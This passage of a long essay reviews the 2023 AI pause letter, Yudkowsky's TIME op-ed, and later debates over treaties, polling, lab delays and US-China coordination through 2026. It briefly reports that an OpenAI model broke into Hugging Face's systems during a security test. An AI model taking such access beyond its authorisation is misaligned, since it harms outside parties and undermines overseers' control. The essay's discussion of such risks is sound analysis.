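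Yudkowsky conceded much of this in a further note on 31 March. He agreed that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that it would be "extraordinary" for an alliance to declare that it would strike a country that had not signed. But he cited the Iraqi reactor as a precedent, and he kept the idea because he thought a plan that needed every country's consent was impossible.

Mowshowitz was less clear about it. He described the airstrike as a last resort in enforcing an international agreement, which makes it sound as if the target had agreed to something. Elsewhere in the post he came much closer to what Yudkowsky proposed, saying that it was reasonable for a consensus of powerful nations to set rules to protect the human race and enforce them, even under threat of retaliation.

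Bombing a country that never signed would be an act of war, and Mowshowitz's definition of a call for violence includes a call to launch a war. Yudkowsky falls outside this definition only because he asked governments to be willing to strike under certain conditions, not to strike anyone now. That makes "call for violence" misleading, since most people would take it to mean riots or bombs. But "enforcing the law" is also misleading, because Yudkowsky was asking the great powers to deter everyone else, including countries that had never accepted the rule.

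A Russian reader under Mowshowitz's post asked whether supporters would also bomb an American data center if China and Russia signed and the United States refused. One American said yes, even if many people died. That answer is at least consistent, but it is hard to imagine any alliance making the threat believable.

### The risk of nuclear war

Some critics went further and falsely claimed that Yudkowsky wanted to use nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz wrote that Yudkowsky had not called for "the first use, or any use" of them, and Yudkowsky said he still supported the taboo against using them first. He had in mind a conventional airstrike. The nuclear risk was that the country under attack might retaliate.

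Yudkowsky illustrated this with an example in which Britain, America and China believe that a large Russian GPU cluster might kill everyone on Earth. They would want to destroy it even if they were certain of nuclear retaliation. If Russia expected them to back down, it might build the cluster anyway, leading to a war that both sides could have avoided. The three countries should therefore announce well in advance what they would do. He added that this would be true even if they were wrong about the danger.

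Mowshowitz agreed with this reasoning, which is sound but limited. Under the policy, however, a mistaken alliance would be risking nuclear war over a harmless building. Yudkowsky also made himself easy to misread by not saying in the op-ed who might start the nuclear exchange he was willing to risk.

### Should he have written it that way?

Mowshowitz would have made the same central request but left out the two widely quoted sentences. He accepted that his version would have been less stark, and he did not say Yudkowsky was wrong to include them, given Yudkowsky's beliefs. Boldness sometimes works, and it is hard to predict which bold statements will help and which will only give opponents something to attack. In this case, the op-ed prompted a question at a White House briefing.

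Mowshowitz was more critical of how Yudkowsky then handled a series of unpleasant hypothetical questions on Twitter. Yudkowsky felt obliged to answer them, joking that he would otherwise "lose all my magic powers". Mowshowitz thought at least two of the answers were both wrong and unwise. He deliberately did not repeat the worst ones, which was considerate but makes his judgement hard to check. He would have ignored many of the questions, since some people ask them only to get a damaging quotation. Still, he admired Yudkowsky for letting anyone see how he reasoned, and thought the world would be better if more people did that.

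His readers were divided. One thought the airstrike sentence had dominated the debate harmfully, but that without it everybody would have asked what use an unenforceable law was. Another complained that Yudkowsky had barely argued for the danger and had left out two standard ideas, that an intelligent system can have almost any goal and that most goals give it a reason to seek power and resources. One person in the Effective Altruism Forum thread had shown the op-ed to four friends who did not work on AI. One friend found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone but still favoured drastically slowing down because experts took the possibility seriously. Another wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought, partly because steps in the argument were missing. A different commenter feared that the op-ed would alienate people who cared about safety but still wanted to use AI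 to improve the world.

Omitting the argument for why AI would kill anyone seems a bigger fault than mentioning an airstrike. An interviewer would have asked about enforcement within a day, and Yudkowsky would have given the same answer. But a reader who does not see why AI would kill anyone cannot judge whether an airstrike is worth it. The sentence about nuclear war also needed the explanation he gave two days later. He has since said TIME gave him one day to write the piece.

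### The book and the draft treaty

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the missing argument at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their proposal was now more specific and at least as strict. According to Asterisk's review of the book, *More Was Possible*, they would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring, at a time when the largest training runs used tens of thousands. The review also reported that more mainstream safety organisations thought such policies were impossible to implement and would ruin the world economy if they were implemented.

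Their institute, MIRI, published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to accompany the book. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations and require advance notice to a new international agency of any run above 10²². Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, so the cap is roughly a twentieth of the line that FLI had wanted to hold in 2023. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. This chip limit fits well with the training cap. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so the largest unmonitored cluster allowed would need two years at full speed to reach the cap.

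The draft is also more explicit about countries that do not sign. They could not own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence, and signatories would have to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to prevent its development in those countries. In a note, MIRI compares the danger of a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory to "a mass thermonuclear exchange".

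According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky told the New York Times that any measure short of a worldwide ban was a "sad little consolation prize on the way to death". He considered OpenAI's managers worse than most and some Anthropic employees better, but thought the law should treat them all the same.

Mowshowitz recommended the book, but in his *Book Review* (2025) he added "probably" to the title's claim that everyone dies. He did not endorse the ban, writing "I am not biting these bullets", because he was still not convinced that there was no other way. He did want governments to start building the ability to agree on and enforce a treaty in case they needed one, and to learn enough about AI to know when they did. He believed that they could monitor large data centers if they all wanted to, although he did not know what they would do about consumer GPUs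 in the long run. The limit of eight chips seemed low to him, but he considered the exact number a secondary question. He also thought that America was now a bigger obstacle to a deal than China, which showed many signs of being open to one.

This is nearly the same position Mowshowitz held in 2023, with the same gap. He said then that much of his hope came from dangerous systems being hard to build and some way off. In the review, he calls most arguments for letting anyone attempt superintelligence terrible and says he has ideas of his own, but does not describe them. He also repeats that the treaty would be enforced like any other, though MIRI's draft plainly extends to non-members.

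### After the attack on Sam Altman's home

The argument about violence resumed in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that he had joined PauseAI's online forum about two years earlier. PauseAI, which campaigns for a treaty against powerful AI, said he had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

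Several people blamed the attack on the rhetoric of AI doom. The NonZero Newsletter quotes OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who said that such ideas "do have consequences", and reports that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan pointed to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read some of the suspect's posts and concluded that talk of existential risk had radicalised him over a long period. Solana had warned about this sort of attack, although nobody died in this one. Mowshowitz replied that nobody knew whether the rhetoric had influenced the suspect or he had gone looking for it.

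Yudkowsky answered in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He had earlier relied only on the difference between lawful and unlawful force, and he now explained why it matters to ordinary people, who can avoid being hurt by learning what the law forbids. He also argued that private violence could not work. If a lab's leader quit or died, someone else would take over, and if one company closed, others would buy its chips. He said that shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay extinction a little, not save 5% of humanity. He compared a terrorist against AI to a parent who kills puppies to cure a child's cancer. However certain the parent is of the diagnosis, killing puppies doesn't cure cancer.

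This answers Solana's abortion comparison better than anything Yudkowsky or Mowshowitz wrote in 2023, though someone desperate might still ignore it. Yudkowsky also stood by the airstrike proposal, this time using the example of North Korea with about 50 nuclear bombs and a data center full of stolen chips. He wanted America and China to tell North Korea to shut the data center down or have it destroyed with conventional weapons. He doubted that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, but thought the risk should not stop America and China.

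In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026), Mowshowitz condemned all violence as immoral and useless, except what the state needs to enforce the law. He again accused the op-ed's critics of bad faith. But he was stricter about language on his own side than he had been three years earlier. He asked people to stop calling AI developers murderers or evil, even if they thought it was accurate, and to stop saying that the labs had brought attacks on themselves. He thought people who believed that superintelligence would kill everyone should keep saying so, as a statement about cause and effect.

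## How labs, the public and governments responded

No lab stopped training because of the pause letter, and no government adopted the ban Yudkowsky proposed. OpenAI published a safety statement on 5 April 2023, the day Mowshowitz posted his answer to the op-ed. The statement covered building increasingly safe systems, learning from real-world use, protecting children, respecting privacy, improving factual accuracy, and further research.

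Mowshowitz accepted all of this as a plan for everyday harms, but objected that OpenAI presented it as its whole approach to safety, without suggesting that anyone there thought AI might one day threaten humanity. He called the statement a step backwards. Daniel Eth, who also writes about AI safety, defended the company by pointing out that its older post on alignment research was still online, so OpenAI might be treating the two problems separately. Mowshowitz answered that a single tweet reaffirming both commitments would mostly clear the matter up. Eth's reading has held up better, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a public statement on extinction risk eight weeks later.

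Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said he did not see how labs could pause effectively unless governments got involved. Later in 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its scaling outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures. Anthropic would decide for itself when the promise applied, whereas FLI had wanted outsiders to check that every lab had stopped. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the promise back to the company three years later, in a letter that Mowshowitz reprinted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

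### Something like a pause

In mid-April 2023 Altman told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 "and won't for some time". China published draft rules for generative AI the same week. Mowshowitz called this excellent news. He wrote that OpenAI and China had both slowed down at least somewhat, for their own reasons, after people had kept insisting that neither ever would.

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was holding off on GPT-5 because it wasn't ready to train a useful one and could get more value out of GPT-4, not because of the letter. One of his readers pointed out that GPT-4 had come three years after GPT-3, so it wasn't odd that OpenAI hadn't started training GPT-5 within weeks. The same reader worried less about a GPT-5 already in training than about one that started later and drew on the lessons of a thousand uses of GPT-4.

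For a while, OpenAI was doing roughly what FLI had asked. But Mowshowitz assumed that Google was meanwhile training its rival to GPT-4 and that Anthropic was preparing to start. When a company postpones something it isn't ready to do, the labs get no practice in stopping together, and it doesn't answer the sceptics who had said that labs would not stop when stopping would hurt them.

The Chinese draft made providers responsible for false output, required training data to be accurate and objective, and demanded a security assessment before a service opened to the public. Mowshowitz thought that even light enforcement would put huge barriers in front of Chinese developers. He conceded that Beijing cared about ideological control rather than extinction, but he still saw "an eager partner in a negotiation". He was too hopeful about the rules, which Beijing softened considerably before issuing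 them in July, exempting research and systems not open to the public. By November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was writing that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

### Which labs passed GPT-4

Mowshowitz said a six-month pause would affect at most three labs, and he was right. No company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 before the pause would have ended, at the end of September 2023. Google announced Gemini Ultra that December, with slightly better scores than GPT-4 on most published tests, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024.

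Labs did not stay at GPT-4's scale for long. The review *AI in 2025* reports that Meta used about 4 × 10²⁵ calculations to train the largest Llama 3 model and xAI used about 3 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, roughly 2 and 15 times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had signed the pause letter, and within weeks he announced that he would start a new AI project, which Mowshowitz called "the worst possible thing" he could do. Any longer pause would have needed at least five labs to agree, including xAI.

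The same review also weakens the case for controlling AI through the size of training runs. Llama 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (which used roughly 20 times GPT-4's compute) all lost out to models that apparently had smaller initial training runs and better tuning afterwards. This largely matches Matthew Barnett's 2023 argument that better methods would keep accumulating while large runs were stopped.

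### What the public thought

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, "citing fears of the 'profound risks to society and humanity'", and asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of those who answered, 41% strongly supported it, 28% somewhat supported it, 9% somewhat opposed it, 4% strongly opposed it, and 18% were not sure.

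Mowshowitz thought the question was slanted and that neutral wording would have found less support. A few days later YouGov tested this by giving each of 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions at random.

| Wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, 3 April | 69% | 13% |
| Original question, 7–11 April | 61% | 19% |
| No arguments from either side | 57% | 22% |
| Arguments from both sides | 60% | 20% |

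He was right about the direction of the effect, but the slanted wording seems to matter little. Support dropped eight points between the two polls when the wording stayed the same, and only four more when the question left out the leaders and their fears. Each version went to only about 330 people, so chance could easily explain those four points.

Other pollsters got similar answers. Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults that April, and AI Impacts, which collects such surveys, lists the result as 51% for a pause and 25% against, after people had read messages from both sides. When the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for caution, asked about a "legally enforced" pause on advanced research, support was 49%. A different YouGov poll in the same list found 80% support for a six-month pause. A pause was popular in every version, but less so when people had read the case against it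 or the question specified legal enforcement.

YouGov had also asked how concerned people were that AI would cause the end of the human race. Mowshowitz put the share who were concerned at 45% in one place, but his breakdown, 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, adds up to 46%. In the second poll, which asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes, 46% were again concerned about AI, and about two-thirds were concerned about each of nuclear weapons and world war.

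Mowshowitz tried to turn these numbers into a scale running from asteroids, which nobody makes sacrifices over, to climate change, which governments spend heavily on. With 39% concerned about asteroids and 62% about climate change, he put AI 30% of the way along. The figures in YouGov's own article are 37% and 52%, which would put AI 60% of the way along. The scale is probably unreliable with either set of figures. Only 43% of the same people were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than were concerned about extinction by AI, which makes little sense if one takes the answers literally.

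Mowshowitz recognized that poll answers supporting a pause were weakly held. He pointed out that about half of Americans tell pollsters they expect a third world war within ten years, and he agreed with the forecaster Nate Silver that concern about AI would not move politicians until people picked it out of a long list of issues. The economist Robin Hanson responded to the pause polls by thanking goodness for elites who ignore public opinion. Mowshowitz said he usually agreed with Hanson about regulation, but he enjoyed seeing the supposed doomers side with the public while Hanson warned of disaster if anyone listened to it.

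### The press and the first official reactions

An investor in more than 50 AI companies wrote a long essay in the *Financial Times* on slowing "the race to God-like AI". Mowshowitz thought one of its graphs was more alarming than anything he would have been comfortable printing. An opinion piece in the *Wall Street Journal* called for a pause longer than six months, as did a professor interviewed by Canada's CBC, who did not believe in existential risk and wanted the time for human rights legislation.

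At the White House, a Fox News reporter told the press secretary that Yudkowsky had predicted everyone on Earth would die. She joked about the reporter's delivery, then turned to the administration's existing work on AI. President Biden's account then posted about algorithmic bias, privacy and disinformation, and did not mention extinction. Italy blocked ChatGPT in the same few days over data protection.

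European lawmakers were drafting an AI Act that regulated uses of AI and left general-purpose systems largely alone, which Mowshowitz considered exactly backwards. They later changed course, and the Act that passed in 2024 puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, about half the estimate for GPT-4. The Act doesn't ban training such models, but it sets a legal threshold based on the size of a training run, as both FLI and Mowshowitz had advocated.

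### Did the two texts widen the debate?

The strongest argument for the letter and the op-ed may be that they widened the Overton window, the range of proposals people can discuss publicly without being dismissed. Mowshowitz at first feared that the op-ed gave its critics too easy a target, but within weeks he came to a similar view. By mid-April he wrote that people should stop worrying about the response and "get the actual information out there".

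Soon afterwards Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published twelve tentative policy ideas, including licences for frontier models and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. Mowshowitz thought all twelve were within the Overton window. He particularly liked an antitrust exemption for labs that cooperate on safety, because he thought the legal risk was overblown but still deterred companies from cooperating. Tyler Cowen thought the proposed security features on chips amounted to a call for a surveillance society, and warned that just proposing these ideas could damage the movement's reputation.

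Researchers began to talk openly about extinction in 2023, but there is no way to tell how much of that the pause letter and the op-ed caused. GPT-4 came out two weeks before the op-ed and would have frightened people anyway. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, had already said in a television interview that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, and in May he left Google to speak freely. The worry also predated ChatGPT. In a 2022 survey of 738 machine learning researchers, 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. One researcher explained that colleagues had kept quiet because the field treated extinction as something like a conspiracy theory.

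On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Altman, Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. Their signatures showed that the heads of the leading labs could now talk about extinction in public, but not whether they would stop, because the statement contained no request to stop anything.

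In October 2025, FLI called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely. That is far closer to Yudkowsky's position than to the six-month pause FLI had asked for in 2023. In FLI's own poll, 64% of Americans wanted no superhuman AI until it was proved safe, or ever, and only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. These figures are not directly comparable with the less lopsided ones from 2023, because FLI asked about superhuman machines and YouGov had asked about "some kinds of AI development".

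### The labs' employees ask for brakes

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They feared that AI would soon automate AI research and that progress would then become too fast for anyone to control. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request.

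In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz called the employees' letter the most important open letter in years. He reprinted a rough count from the first evening, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Senior people had signed at a much higher rate, but xAI was conspicuously missing.

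The signers made Jess Riedel's case for coordinating early, this time without claiming that it was already time to stop. The number of signatures also suggests that the 2023 letter did not stop people from listening to later ones, as Leopold Aschenbrenner had feared it would. However, the drafters took care to avoid the word "pause", and one OpenAI employee called this the first such letter to seem "meaningfully reasonable". Nate Soares found it decent by 2024 standards but still too soft, since it never mentioned that AI might kill everyone. Mowshowitz thought the letter was deliberately vague and that the signers it attracted justified this.

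Mowshowitz supported a pause in 2023, although he thought the next model was probably harmless. In 2026, with far more capable models in use, he wrote that until that month he would have opposed forcing labs to slow down, because it was premature and the tools for it were poor. He had wanted to prepare for a pause without imposing one. His view changed after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a security test.

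Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued that the labs were no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because the danger was now great enough that each should stop regardless of what the others did. If so, the old objection that labs would never agree is much weaker, since stopping would be in each lab's own interest even without an agreement. Mowshowitz did not quite accept this, but was "a lot less confident" than two weeks earlier. He was glad that OpenAI was deliberately slowing its development, though Altman had no interest in an extended pause.

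### Anthropic's six weeks

Four months later, Anthropic did delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said it was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of the finished model. No incident forced the decision. He still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but was convinced that labs needed to slow down. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails.

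Anthropic's six-week delay is a small test of the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic accepted the setback without waiting for the others. But it chose the length itself and continued its other research, so the commitment is much weaker than what FLI wanted.

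It may also have achieved very little. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of its length, though he thought the model's estimate was slightly too low. At the same rate, a six-month delay would gain nine to thirteen days. The comparison is loose, because Lifland was modelling one lab at a time when AI does much of the research, but it supports Mowshowitz's 2023 view that a pause in training would do little by itself.

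Lifland expected more from another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. He estimated that keeping this wait as progress accelerated would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed as law would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Lifland also valued the shorter wait as practice. Mowshowitz had made the same argument for a pause, though this measure appears to slow AI down more.

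### Washington and Beijing

In 2023, Cowen warned that a voluntary pause would draw in politicians who might never leave. Politicians got involved even though no pause took place. In May 2026, Mowshowitz reported that the White House wanted to see frontier models in advance and be able to veto their release, and that it had already blocked wider access to Anthropic's Mythos. When an official compared the plan to the approval of new drugs, Mowshowitz called that "the actual worst option" unless the goal was to strangle or pause American AI while China carried on, an objection Cowen could have made in 2023.

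Critics of the pause tended to treat any cooperation with China as hopeless, which now looks too pessimistic. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. However, a hotline would not limit training runs, and neither government has accepted anything like the treaty Yudkowsky proposed.

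People still disagree about how much the United States could safely do alone. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei that the country has a large enough lead over China to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back. Lifland thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require a deal with China. He wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious. Amodei wanted to coordinate with China while keeping the export controls on chips, and Mowshowitz supported three bills to tighten them. Neither explained why China would trust an offer to slow down together from a country that was also trying to keep it behind.
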